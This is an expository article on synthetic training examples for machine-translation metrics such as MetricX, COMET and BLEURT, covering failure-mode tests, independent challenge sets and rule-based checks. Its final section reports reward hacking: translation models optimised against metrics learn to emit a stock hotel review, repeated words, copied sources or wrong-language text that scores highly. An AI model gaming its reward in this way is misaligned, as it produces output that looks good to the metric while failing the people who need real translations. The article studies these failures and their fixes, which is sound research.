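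Synthetic examples helped most with empty lines. Without these examples, a metric with 13 billion parameters scored the real translation above an empty line only about half the time. This would happen if the metric gave every empty line a middling score, because about half the real translations would score higher. That fits the conjecture that a network outputs something close to its average when the input is unfamiliar, although random scores would also produce 50%. Adding more DA ratings alone made almost no difference, probably because hardly any of the rated translations are empty. Synthetic examples cut the errors from 340 to 41, and adding DA ratings as well cut them to 19.

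The version with neither addition could already tell gibberish made of random words from a translation. It made one error in 700, and the others made two. The pretrained network, the human ratings or the two together were enough for this. The 41,000 gibberish examples in the first stage therefore had almost no errors to correct on this test, though they may have moved the scores further towards 25.

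Unrelated sentences and undertranslations lie between these two extremes. Errors on unrelated sentences fell from 133 to 55 with DA ratings and to 6 with synthetic examples. Errors on undertranslations fell from 125 to 71 with DA ratings and to 15 with synthetic examples. Adding DA ratings to the synthetic examples brought no further gain in either category. The partial gain from DA ratings makes sense for undertranslation, since raters do penalise real systems for dropping phrases but rarely see one drop 80% of a sentence.

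The same script generated the test outputs and the training examples, which matters more for truncated translations than for empty ones. Empty outputs are all identical, so a metric that penalises one should penalise the rest. Truncated translations vary, but the script only removes words from the end, so a score of 96% is weak evidence that the metric would catch a system that drops a clause from the middle. In the train sentence, the script might produce *The train to Prague* but never *The train leaves at nine today*, which is fluent but omits the destination. The test also checks only the order of each pair, so a metric can pass with penalties that are far too small.

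### Duplication, a failure left out of training

The duplication row has to be read differently because the developers made a set of duplicated translations for training but left it out after noticing that their metrics recognised duplicates without it. Duplication is therefore a held-out failure mode, covered by the test but not by the synthetic training data, so the row gives some idea of whether training on one kind of degenerate output protects against another. The table gives the number of errors in 700, calculated from the published percentages.

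| Scoring | Neither addition | DA ratings | Synthetic examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference | 87 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Without reference | 259 | 15 | 109 | 13 |

Training on empty lines, gibberish, unrelated sentences and truncated ones partly carried over to duplicates, removing a little more than half of the errors on them, both with and without a reference. Training on real DA ratings removed about 95% of those errors. Adding synthetic examples to the DA ratings made no noticeable difference.

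The gap is widest when the metric has no reference. The version with neither addition was right only 63% of the time. Synthetic examples raised that to 84.43%, DA ratings to 97.86% and both together to 98.14%. A reference makes the task easier because a translation twice as long as the reference stands out. Without one, the metric has to estimate the right length from a source in another language.

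It isn't obvious why the DA ratings helped so much, since exact duplicates must be rare in them. One explanation is that the DA ratings cover many more languages and weaker systems than the MQM ratings, and weak systems repeat themselves. The metric may have learned from partial repetitions that repetition is bad. Another possibility is that all four versions learned to recognise duplicates from DA ratings in the first stage, and training on MQM ratings alone in the second stage made them worse at it. In that case, the additional DA ratings only prevented forgetting. Testing the metric at the end of the first stage would help distinguish the two explanations.

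Adding DA ratings raised agreement with human scores on a separate DA test set by up to 2 percentage points for segments and 5 for whole systems, without meaningfully lowering agreement on the MQM test. After the competition, the developers found that one DA rating for every ten MQM ratings worked better than one for every four.

The result for duplicates is probably a favourable case of carry-over. The developers left duplication out because the metric was already doing well on it, not because they had chosen in advance to test that category. If the metric had failed on duplicates, they would presumably have kept the duplication training set, and there would be no held-out result to report. A fairer test would leave out each category in turn, retrain the metric and measure its errors on the missing one. The result might be much worse for empty lines and undertranslation, where DA ratings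 helped less.

Unlike these four versions, the metric Google released was also trained on perfect multi-sentence translations. That shouldn't lead it to score duplicated translations higher, because their sources are still short. The performance figures on Google's model card measure agreement with human raters, so they don't show whether this is true.

### A narrower set of examples in MetricX-23

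The version of MetricX-23 submitted to the 2023 competition was trained on only two kinds of synthetic example, empty lines and copies of the reference. MetricX-24's developers ran it on the same test. The table compares it with two of the four versions of MetricX-24, again with references.

| Category | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24, neither addition | MetricX-24, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100.00 | 51.43 | 97.29 |
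| Gibberish | 100.00 | 99.86 | 99.71 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 88.14 | 81.00 | 98.71 |
| Undertranslation | 57.75 | 68.75 | 96.25 |
| Duplication | 38.14 | 87.57 | 99.43 |
| Missing punctuation | 66.01 | 83.66 | 82.35 |
| Reference-matching | 94.00 | 76.00 | 75.14 |

MetricX-23 did very well on the two categories it had trained on and poorly on several others. It got every empty line right but did little better than chance on undertranslation, where translations were truncated to remove most of their words. An empty line is the extreme case of this error, so the metric seems to have learned to reject empty candidates specifically rather than to penalize missing content in general.

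On duplicates it did worse than chance, failing to score the single translation above the doubled one in 433 of 700 cases. The reference copies may have contributed by teaching the metric to reward overlap with the reference, since a doubled translation overlaps with it heavily. But MetricX-24 also trained on reference copies, and its synthetic examples reduced errors on duplicates, so this can't be the whole explanation.

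The two metrics differ in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. Both start from the same pretrained network, but MetricX-23 uses only the candidate and the reference, while MetricX-24 can also use the source. Google trained MetricX-23 on DA ratings up to 2020 and MQM ratings up to 2021, with no DA ratings in the second stage. MetricX-24 had more recent data. The version of MetricX-24 with neither addition was trained without synthetic examples, yet it beat MetricX-23 by 11 points on undertranslation and by 49 on duplication. Something other than synthetic data must explain that gap, unless the two narrow categories did harm. The jump from 57.75% to 96.25% on undertranslation therefore doesn't measure the effect of the wider set of examples. The four versions of MetricX-24 give a better estimate of that effect, a gain on undertranslation of 27.5 points without DA ratings and 14 with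 them.

### Missing full stops and copied references

The missing-punctuation examples did not work. When the metric had a reference, adding synthetic examples to MQM ratings raised accuracy from 83.66% to 84.97%, apparently a gain of two items out of 153. Adding them to MQM and DA ratings together lowered accuracy by five items. Without a reference, the synthetic examples made the metric worse.

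The developers blame imperfect references, which gave some of these examples labels that were much too good. The squared-error loss is a second reason. A missing full stop should change the score by only a fraction of a point, so a metric that ignores it is off by perhaps 0.5, and the example adds 0.25 to the loss. An empty line scored 20 points too well adds 400, which is 1,600 times as much. Among two million ordinary ratings, 410 empty lines can therefore still affect training, but 410 missing full stops barely do. Increasing their share of the training data might help, but it would also increase the influence of the wrong labels.

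On reference copies, synthetic examples raised accuracy from 76.00% to 79.86%, but DA ratings lowered it, and the version trained with both scored 75.14%, slightly below where it started. The opposing effects were clearer in the non-hybrid metric, which always has a reference. DA ratings alone reduced its accuracy from 77% to 64%, and synthetic examples alone raised it to 83%. The drop from DA ratings is consistent with MetricX-23, where a metric trained only on them passed the same kind of check 31% of the time.

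MetricX-23 nevertheless reached 94% on this category. MetricX-24's developers suggest that MetricX-23's older training data or narrower set of synthetic examples may be the reason. The share of reference copies in the training data seems at least as likely an explanation, since they made up 2% of MetricX-23's second stage and only 0.02% of MetricX-24's. A reference copy also produces a smaller error than an empty line. Scoring it 2 instead of 0 adds only 4 to the loss, so a few hundred reference copies affect training much less than the same number of empty lines.

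However, a lower score here may not be a defect. MetricX-24 takes the source as input, and a system's translation is sometimes better than the human one. If the reference has a mistake that the system avoided, a good metric should rank the system's translation higher, but this test would count that as an error. Some of the 25% may be errors of this kind, but nobody has checked how many, so it is hard to judge a metric's quality from either a high or a low score in this category.

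### Agreement with human raters

All this would be of little use if it made the metric worse at its ordinary job. The developers checked the four versions against MQM ratings from the 2023 competition, except for English–Chinese, where the ratings were for news texts from the 2022 competition. They repeated the Chinese–English test with a second set of references. For single segments, the percentages of pairs in the right order were:

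| Language pair | Neither addition | DA ratings | Synthetic examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 61.17 | 60.75 | 61.75 | 61.11 |
| Chinese–English | 54.63 | 54.89 | 54.38 | 55.00 |
| Chinese–English, second references | 55.52 | 55.58 | 55.43 | 55.82 |
| English–Chinese | 57.43 | 57.65 | 57.73 | 57.02 |

Adding synthetic examples to MQM ratings improved two of four results and worsened the other two, while adding them to MQM and DA ratings improved three and worsened one. The largest change in either direction was about 0.6 points. Only English–German improved both times, while English–Chinese improved in one comparison and worsened in the other.

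The changes look larger for whole systems, but no comparison changed by more than two pairs of systems. The synthetic examples raised English–Chinese accuracy from 85.90% to 88.46%, which is two more pairs in the right order out of 78. They lowered English–German accuracy from 100% to 98.48%, which is one fewer pair out of 66.

The developers trained each version only once, from one random starting point, and repeated runs of the same recipe give different results. Earlier work on MetricX-23 gives a rough idea of the variation. Over three runs of its final recipe, Google found a standard deviation of 0.19 points for English–German segments and 0.13 for Chinese–English, on the previous year's test set. A difference between two single runs varies more than either run does, so most of the changes in the table from adding synthetic examples could be due to chance. The fall from 340 to 41 errors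 on empty lines is far too large to attribute to chance, but small differences between versions, such as 96% against 98% on a failure mode, could easily disappear in a second run.

When Google raised the synthetic share of MetricX-23's DA data from 0.4% to 2%, segment-level agreement slowly declined. At 1%, the share Google chose as a compromise, accuracy was 0.2 points lower for English–German and 0.8 lower for Chinese–English than with no synthetic examples. With MQM data, by contrast, a 2% share slightly improved agreement on nearly every measure and raised the correlation with human scores for English–German segments from 0.476 to 0.500. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier also saw a small loss when they mixed synthetic examples with DA ratings in HydraQE. Neither team established why DA ratings are more sensitive. One possible reason is that clipped DA ratings give an empty line and a mediocre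 translation the same label, so the synthetic examples blur a distinction the metric has to make.

Juraska and colleagues replaced the underlying network and the input format for MetricX-25 but kept a small proportion of the synthetic examples in both training stages. The metric predicts two kinds of human score, and in the second stage they added synthetic examples to the training data for each. Their experiments varied the human ratings and the inputs but not the synthetic examples, and again used one run per version. The evidence for what the synthetic examples contribute to MetricX therefore still comes mainly from the four versions of its predecessor.

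## What independent tests found

Google tested MetricX-24 on outputs from the same script that produced its training examples, and checked only whether a bad output ranked below a good one. Since 2023, a team at Canada's National Research Council has tested each generation of MetricX on the team's own inputs and examined the scores themselves, with less favourable results.

### How the Canadian tests work

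The team submits its collection, the Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC), to WMT, whose participants run their metrics on it and return the scores. One part contains weak translations from systems saved early in training. Another part, added in 2024, covers special cases such as empty strings.

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024), in *MSLC24*, tested empty strings in two ways. Some items have a real source and reference but an empty output, a failure that MetricX trains on. Others have an empty source and reference but some text as the output, as if a system had invented it. None of MetricX's synthetic categories has an empty source. The items come in four lengths: a punctuation mark, a word, a short phrase, and a full sentence or short paragraph. Each test has ten items of each length in English–German and English–Spanish, and five in Japanese–Chinese. To judge whether a score was high or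 low, the researchers compared it with the best and worst scores that the same metric gave to competing systems' translations of WMT's news texts.

The test has ten items per length, so it can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. The team presents its smallest tests as a guide to what deserves further study. One of the three researchers, Chi-kiu Lo, also developed YiSi-1, a metric that does well on empty strings.

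### Scores for empty outputs

The 2023 results came about by accident. One system had returned empty translations for 14 Hebrew segments, and Lo and colleagues noticed that the source and the reference for each were just a full stop. The table shows the average score each metric gave these empty translations. The last column shows where that score falls in the metric's range on the Hebrew–English news data, from 0% (worst) to 100% (best).

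| Metric | Average score | Range on the news data | Position in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 to 100 | 0% |
| MetricX-23 | −25.597 | −25.618 to 0.198 | 0.1% |
| MetricX-23, no reference | −24.546 | −24.557 to 0.848 | 0.04% |
| COMET | 0.796 | 0.287 to 0.995 | 72% |
| xCOMET (ensemble) | 0.917 | 0.291 to 0.994 | 89% |

MetricX-23 had trained on empty lines labelled with the worst score, and it gave the empty translations in this test nearly the worst score it could. xCOMET, whose synthetic hallucinations include no empty lines, scored them close to the top. This may not be a success for synthetic training, because the missing text was only a lone full stop and it is unclear which metric was right. In Google's MQM scheme, the penalty is 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to count as a translation, according to *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*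 (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024). A human rater might therefore have scored the segments more as xCOMET did. The 14 segments also amount to one test case repeated 14 times.

The 2024 test also used longer texts. MetricX-24 and xCOMET gave empty outputs mid-range to high scores. Several metrics did better. BLEU, YiSi-1 and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, gave every empty output a zero. COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, gave empty outputs lower scores the more text was missing, and scored missing full sentences near the bottom of its range. This is sensible because leaving out a sentence is worse than leaving out a comma. GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a general-purpose language model for a score, usually gave empty outputs its lowest score but occasionally gave one its highest.

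MetricX-24 also did badly on text produced from an empty source, scoring some of these outputs above every translation in the news test data. Most of these high-scoring outputs were punctuation marks, but some were words and phrases. Knowles and colleagues consider the high scores for punctuation partly excusable because a translation sometimes needs an extra mark. COMET-22 again gave lower scores to longer texts.

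In 2025, Knowles and colleagues repeated the test with ten Japanese–Chinese items of each length. MetricX-25 scored empty outputs in the middle of its range overall and somewhat higher when the missing text was short. A version of COMET that converts its scores to ranks within each language pair mostly gave empty outputs low scores.

### Why a good ranking can hide a poor score

These results seem to contradict the 97% pairwise accuracy that Google measured for MetricX-24 on empty translations. They don't, because pairwise accuracy depends only on order. Suppose a metric gives every empty output the same score $e$, on the scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), and $s$ is its score for a real translation. Then

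$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \Pr(s < e).$$

If 97% of real translations score below 8, an $e$ of 8 gives an accuracy of 97%. But a readable sentence with one major and three minor errors would also score 8. Raising $e$ to 25 would improve the accuracy by at most three percentage points, even though it would change the score completely.

The two tests also compare empty outputs with different things. Google uses a translation of the same source, while the Canadian team uses translations of news texts. If the source is *Danke*, a metric where lower scores are better could give *Thank you* a 0.1 and an empty output a 2. It would rank those two correctly, but the empty output would still score better than many translated news sentences.

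To choose between two translations of one sentence, a metric only has to rank them correctly. When comparing whole systems, the size of each score also matters, because a system's score is an average. If a system leaves 5% of its segments empty and averages 3 on the rest, the empty segments raise its average by 0.25 if each scores 8, and by 1.1 if each scores 25. Freitag and colleagues estimated that two English–German systems must differ by 0.52 on MetricX-24 for 80% confidence that human ratings would differ significantly. Only the larger increase exceeds that threshold, so the comparison would miss the empty segments if each scored 8.

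The arithmetic explains how both results can be true, but not why MetricX-24 gives such scores after training on empty lines labelled 25. There are several possible explanations, but nobody has tested them, since the Canadian team works with finished metrics and doesn't retrain them.

One possible explanation is that the metric's training data included few empty translations of single words, because the synthetic empty lines are paired with WMT references, which are mostly sentences. This could account for high scores on words and punctuation, but it is unlikely to explain them fully. MetricX-23 was trained on the same kind of pairs, and it gave an empty translation of a full stop close to its worst possible score.

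The number of examples is another possible explanation. MetricX-24's second stage of training included about 410 empty lines, a far smaller share than in MetricX-23's. That may be enough to keep empty outputs ranked below real translations, but not enough to push their scores all the way to 25 after the change of scale.

MetricX-25 may have a separate problem because its uncapped scale does not match the old synthetic labels. If the worst news passage scored 50, an empty output that scored 25, matching its label, would fall in the middle of the range.

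Random variation is too small to explain a score in the middle of the range instead of at the bottom. When the Canadian team scored the same German translations twice with the reference-free version of MetricX-24, the scores differed by at most 7.3% of the metric's range. That much variation is still worrying when people use the metric to compare similar systems.

Google could easily narrow down the explanations by publishing the scores that MetricX-24 gave to the 700 empty outputs in its own test. If the scores are close to 25, the problem is probably confined to short or unusual inputs. If they are closer to 10, the synthetic examples trained the metric to rank empty outputs correctly but not to score them badly enough.

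### Wrong languages and very weak systems

Output in the wrong language is one of the failure modes that MetricX's synthetic examples don't cover. Knowles and colleagues tested it in 2024 with ten English source texts meant for translation into German. They compared a good German translation, a Spanish translation, and a mixture of the two. A similar mixture for the train sentence would be something like *The train to Prague part à neuf heures today*. The table shows how many times out of ten each metric scored one version at least as high as another.

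| Metric | German at least as high as Spanish | Mixture at least as high as Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 10 | 10 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 10 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | 10 | 3 |
| MetricX-24 | 10 | 2 |
| MetricX-24, no reference | 10 | 0 |
| xCOMET, no reference | 6 | 2 |
| CometKiwi, no reference | 4 | 1 |

MetricX-24 always ranked the German translation at least as high as the Spanish one, even without a reference translation. CometKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, did so only four times in ten. But MetricX-24 usually scored pure Spanish higher than text that was partly German.

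MetricX-25 shows the same pattern, even though Juraska and colleagues had added the names of both languages to its input. In the 2025 test, where the output should have been Chinese, it scored English text above a mixture of English and Chinese in 16 of 18 cases. Every baseline metric that used a reference scored the mixture higher in all 18. Naming the target language evidently does not make MetricX-25 give that language much weight. The correct ranking is debatable, though, because a reader who knows only English would prefer the English text, and Knowles and colleagues accept that it depends on the audience. The 2025 comparison also does not show whether MetricX-25 would score a correct Chinese translation above an English one, which matters more in practice.

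The 2025 collection covers very weak systems by including output from six snapshots of a Japanese–Chinese system. MetricX-25 had some difficulty ranking the worst of these correctly. Another metric, UvA-MT, rated the nonsense from the earliest snapshot about as highly as the output of systems competing at WMT, although it had given most empty outputs very low scores. Success on empty strings therefore doesn't reliably predict how a metric handles other bad output.

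The synthetic examples for MetricX may not help much with such rankings. Every gibberish example has the same label, and only the truncated translations train the metric to score one very bad output above another. Text length may also have contributed, because the metrics scored this collection as whole documents, which are longer than most of the texts MetricX was trained on.

### Tests on ordinary translation errors

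MetricX does much better on the kinds of errors that working systems make. In WMT's 2024 competition, Freitag and colleagues compared 26 metrics with ratings by professional translators and trained raters. MetaMetrics-MT (0.725), MetricX-24 (0.721) and xCOMET (0.719) shared first place, based on their average scores over six tests of agreement with those ratings. MetaMetrics-MT combines several metrics and relies heavily on the previous version of MetricX. Without reference translations, MetricX-24 scored 0.714 and came in the second group. Two of the organisers, Markus Freitag and Daniel Deutsch, also work on MetricX, so this test is less independent than the Canadian one.

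The competition could hardly have revealed the problem with empty outputs. The organisers tested only rankings, reasoning that people mostly use metrics to rank systems or translations, and dropped the one measure that took account of the size of the scores. They also excluded the Canadian team's own translation system as an outlier, because its English–German output averaged 13.46 MQM points while the next worst system averaged 5.07. A metric could therefore share first place, as MetricX-24 and xCOMET did, while giving empty outputs respectable scores.

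MetricX-24 also did well in tests by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). For *Machine Translation Metrics are better in evaluating Linguistic Errors on LLMs*, Avramidis, Manakhimova and colleagues (2024) wrote source sentences that each test one linguistic difficulty, such as an idiom or a verb tense. They collected translations from 100 real systems and used linguists and text-matching rules to help label them correct or incorrect. A metric passes if it scores the correct translation above the incorrect one. On English–German, MetricX-24 had the highest average across the categories of difficulty, 81.0%, compared with 79.9% for COMET-22 and 66.5% for BLEU. On English–Russian, a reference-based version of MetricX-24 came first with 82.5%.

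These errors come from real systems, not a script, so the results suggest that training on crude synthetic examples did not stop MetricX from detecting finer errors. Without a version trained on human ratings alone for comparison, we can't tell whether the synthetic examples helped. MetricX-24 was weaker in some categories. On German quotation marks, it was right 62.2% of the time, against 72.4% for COMET-22. On Russian negation, it was right 58.7% of the time, against 83.5% for chrF, which doesn't model meaning. Like WMT's competition, the DFKI test checks only how a metric ranks translations.

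The 2025 competition was harder, with longer passages, more difficult sources and a wider variety of languages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.621 for MetricX-25 on the 14 language pairs with references, compared with 0.657 for BLEU and 0.672 for chrF. The organisers were surprised that such simple metrics did so well and could not fully explain it. The result provides little evidence about synthetic examples, since COMET-22 did about as badly as MetricX-25, but it shows that a metric that ranks at the top one year may do poorly on harder texts the next.

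WMT (2026) again ran a competition for metrics as part of its latest conference, scheduled for 28–29 October in Budapest, and invited researchers to submit new challenge sets by 16 July. According to WMT, the main ranking in the scoring task depends on correlation with human scores, so it would still not penalize a metric whose scores are all too high by the same amount. No results from this round on empty or wrong-language output had turned up by early December 2026.

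### Rules outside the model

In their paper on COMET's pitfalls, Zouhar and colleagues proposed handling empty strings and wrong languages outside the metric's neural network. Before calling the metric, a program can check whether the output is empty and run a language identifier to check that it is in the requested language. If either check fails, the program can assign the worst score. This requires no training examples, doesn't affect the scores of ordinary translations, and gives the same answer for a word as for a paragraph. Freitag and colleagues mention that the organisers of the 2024 competition had added a penalty for empty output to one metric, PrismRef. Its larger version was among the metrics that gave empty strings low scores in the Canadian test.

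Similar rules could cover some of the other failures, though each has gaps:

| Failure | Possible rule | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reject output that contains only spaces | Accepts a lone full stop |
| Copied from the source | Reject output identical to the source | Rejects names and numbers that should stay the same, and accepts a copy with one word changed |
| Wrong language | Run a language identifier | Makes mistakes on short texts, similar languages and languages with little data |
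| Duplicated | Reject output whose two halves match | Accepts a second copy with small changes |
| Truncated | Reject output much shorter than the source | Accepts a long sentence that has lost one clause |
| Fluent but unrelated | None that is simple | A program has to compare meanings |

Rules work best for failures that can be defined exactly, such as empty strings. An unrelated sentence can have the right length, language and punctuation, so detecting it takes a model that can compare it with the source or the reference. Synthetic examples of this failure helped MetricX-24 considerably. Language identification falls between these two cases. Knowles and colleagues warn that good identifiers may not exist for languages with little data, which are the languages where weak systems are most common.

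Even the rule for empty strings requires judgement. If it gives every empty output the worst score, the 14 Hebrew full stops count as complete failures, as they did for MetricX-23. A more careful rule would make an exception for sources that contain only punctuation, and would also need to give full marks when both the source and the output are empty.

SEGALE-QE, a 2025 competitor that Lavie and colleagues describe, combines a rule with a trained metric. It splits a long text into sentences and matches each sentence of the translation with its source. A sentence without a counterpart, such as one the translation omits, automatically gets 25, the worst score. MetricX scores the rest, and SEGALE-QE averages the results. On the 14 language pairs with references, SEGALE-QE agreed with human raters slightly less than the reference-free version of MetricX-25, at 0.581 against 0.602. On the two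 pairs without references, it agreed slightly more, at 0.570 against 0.554. The two metrics differ in more than this rule, so these figures don't isolate the rule's effect.

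## When translations are optimised against the metric

The tests described so far used bad outputs that people scripted or collected without regard to how a metric would score them. Using a metric to improve a translation system is a harder test of the metric, because the outputs then depend on its scores. The three main methods are minimum Bayes risk decoding, minimum risk training and reinforcement learning. The first generates many translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the best score. The other two change the translation model so that it produces high-scoring translations more often.

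### Choosing among a hundred samples

Minimum Bayes risk decoding starts by drawing a pool $C$ of random translations from the model. There is no human translation to compare them with, so each sample serves as a stand-in reference for the others. The program then outputs

$$y^* = \arg\max_{h \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

where $x$ is the source and $u(x, h, h')$ is the metric's score for $h$ with $h'$ as the reference. The winner is the sample that, according to the metric, agrees best with the rest of the pool. If the metric hardly reacts to a certain kind of error, samples with that error can win on small advantages elsewhere.

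Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the method to look for such errors in COMET. They drew 100 sample translations for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction, German–English and English–German. In the translations selected using COMET, they noticed wrong numbers and misspelled names, even where most of the samples had them right. In one example, a musician leaves his band in 1970 in the German source but in 1980 in the selected translation.

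They then automatically checked the numbers in all the winners against the source, and the names of people against a human translation. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of items in the output that are correct with the share of expected items that appear in the output. Beam search, the usual way of finding a highly probable translation, uses no metric.

| Method of choosing | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
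|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| COMET | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| COMET, retrained | 92.65 | 90.17 | 66.48 | 60.48 |

The automatic check counts some correct translations as errors, such as *15:00* for *3 pm*, so Amrhein and Sennrich also checked the number mismatches by hand. Real errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++ and 7.2% with COMET. A later version of COMET, trained to predict MQM scores, reached 16.6%. They checked only the original metrics by hand, so only the F1 scores allow a comparison with the retrained one.

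### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the weakness directly by changing one thing in a human translation and recording how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average and changing a name by 0.068. The same kinds of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232, even though a wrong digit can mislead a reader far more than a misspelled noun. The pattern was the same when they damaged beam-search translations and compared them with two human translations instead of samples, so the poor quality of the samples does not explain it.

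They suspected that errors in numbers and names were too rare in COMET's training data, so they made synthetic examples. Wherever a German–English or English–German system output contained a number or a name, their script added, removed or replaced a digit or letter, or swapped the whole number. The label was the human rating of the original output minus a fixed penalty, so a bad translation still got a low label after the edit. This avoids a problem with MetricX's truncated examples, whose labels ignore the quality of the translation before the cut. They added about 61,000 synthetic examples to 640,000 rated ones.

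The table shows the average fall in score for COMET and for three versions retrained with different penalties. The last two columns show the fall when an unchanged copy of the source or an unrelated sentence replaces the human translation, averaged from the published figures for the two directions.

| Version | Number changed | Name changed | Noun changed | Source copied | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
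| Original | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Penalty 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| Penalty 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.58 | 1.36 |

With the largest penalty, COMET's sensitivity to wrong numbers rose about tenfold, but the translations it selected improved much less. Retraining closed between 16% and 41% of the gap to beam search, depending on the column of the earlier table, and in every column BLEU or chrF++ still did better. One reason may be that random samples differ in many ways at once. A wrong year now lowers a sample's score by about 0.4, but the sample is still selected if the rest of the sentence scores 0.5 better. Replacing a single digit also still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's pretrained network represents different numbers almost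 identically, which fine-tuning may not easily undo.

As a side effect, the retraining seems to have made the metric less sensitive to copied sources. With the largest penalty, copying the source lowered the score by little more than half as much as before. In German–English it lowered the score by 0.31, less than the average of 0.42 for a wrong number. A copied source contains every number and name in its original form, so a metric trained to detect mismatched numbers and names may score it higher. This is a guess, and with only one model for each penalty, some of the change could be chance. Even so, copying later appeared as an exploit in reinforcement learning.

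Agreement with human ratings did not suffer, as the correlation for whole systems changed by 0.006 or less on average across 18 language pairs. Amrhein and Sennrich also varied the share of synthetic data from none to all of it. Sensitivity to numbers and names, relative to nouns, increased most at about 10%. Agreement with raters improved slightly at 10% and 25%, then slowly declined. They suggest that sensitivity falls at higher shares because, when nearly every example contains a wrong number or name, there are few correct ones for contrast, and the metric can fit the penalty by lowering all its scores.

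### A hotel review for every source

Minimum risk training compares a model's translations with a human one and adjusts the model to reduce the expected cost of its output:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{\hat{y} \in Y(x)} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here $y$ is the human translation of $x$, $Y(x)$ is a set of candidates from the model, $P$ is the probability the model gives each one, and $\Delta$ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. Minimising $R$ shifts probability towards candidates that score well.

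Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models in this way against six metrics, with 12 candidates per sentence. With BLEURT as the metric, the English–German and English–Chinese models collapsed. The English–German model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to translate almost anything as a clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and the helpful staff. Two nearly identical versions of this review accounted for 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was *123* and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine.

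Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations. They found many hotel reviews in the translation models' training data, which made this kind of sentence easy for the models to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data, which include much generated text, had a similar bias. Training against BARTScore, a metric that rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, instead produced the word *Mallorca!* repeated over and over. Models trained against COMET did not collapse, and neither did models trained against BLEURT to translate into English.

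Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse in two ways. One was to mix in the standard training loss, which raises the probability of each word of the human translation. The other was to optimise the average of BLEURT and a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which compares texts word by word. They measured the variety of the output by the entropy of its sentence frequencies. It was 6.58 with BLEURT alone, about what 96 equally common sentences would give, and 11.55 with either pair of metrics. The second figure is the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so the output contained practically no repeats.

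Neither remedy changes BLEURT, which would still give the hotel review 0.87. Following Google's approach would have meant adding the review to BLEURT's training data as a bad translation of many sources, which Yan and colleagues did not try. MetricX does train on unrelated sentences, but its script picks them at random, while the hotel review came from thousands of training steps that rewarded high BLEURT scores.

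### Metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a training method that needs no human translations. In each round, the model produces eight candidates for each source, a reference-free metric selects the best, and the model is trained on the selected translations. When the metric was a reference-free version of COMET, rewards rose while quality fell in three of four settings. In one Chinese–English example, a correct translation about drinking Red Label whisky scored 2.84. The same translation followed by an invented list of drinking tips scored 5.60, and a translation into German scored 4.58. Such errors could remain rare for most of training and then spread quickly.

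He et al. fixed this with a rule that excludes any candidate in the wrong language or with an implausible length relative to the source. The effect was largest for a model translating between Ukrainian, Czech and English. Without the rule, its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, although its COMET score improved slightly. With the rule, its BLEURT score rose to 65.9. He et al. warn that the rule misses hallucinations of normal length.

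More recent projects often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares $G$ candidates for the same source. Each candidate's reward $r_k$ becomes an advantage, which sets how far training raises or lowers that candidate's probability:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the order of the candidates matter more than the size of the differences between their scores. Suppose seven of eight candidates are translations with the same score and the eighth is a copy of the source that scores higher. The copy's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6, whether it leads by a tenth of a point or ten points. Real translations vary in score, which weakens the effect, but a small error in the metric can still have a large influence.

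Under the formula, the middling scores that MetricX-24 gave to empty outputs should do little harm when the other candidates are good, because an empty output still scores below average. But if the model translates a language so badly that its real attempts score worse, an empty output could get the highest score.

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter model that covers about 100 languages. The reward was MetricX-24, used without references. They then added two safeguards, a language check and a comparison of words between source and translation. The table gives spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU, averaged over translation to and from seven languages, and length in tokens, the units of text the model processes.

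| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Average length | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67 | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.43 | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 3.96 | 79 | 13.0 |
| MetricX-24, language check and word alignment | 4.44 | 65 | 19.5 |
| Human translations, for comparison | 0.00 | 62 | |

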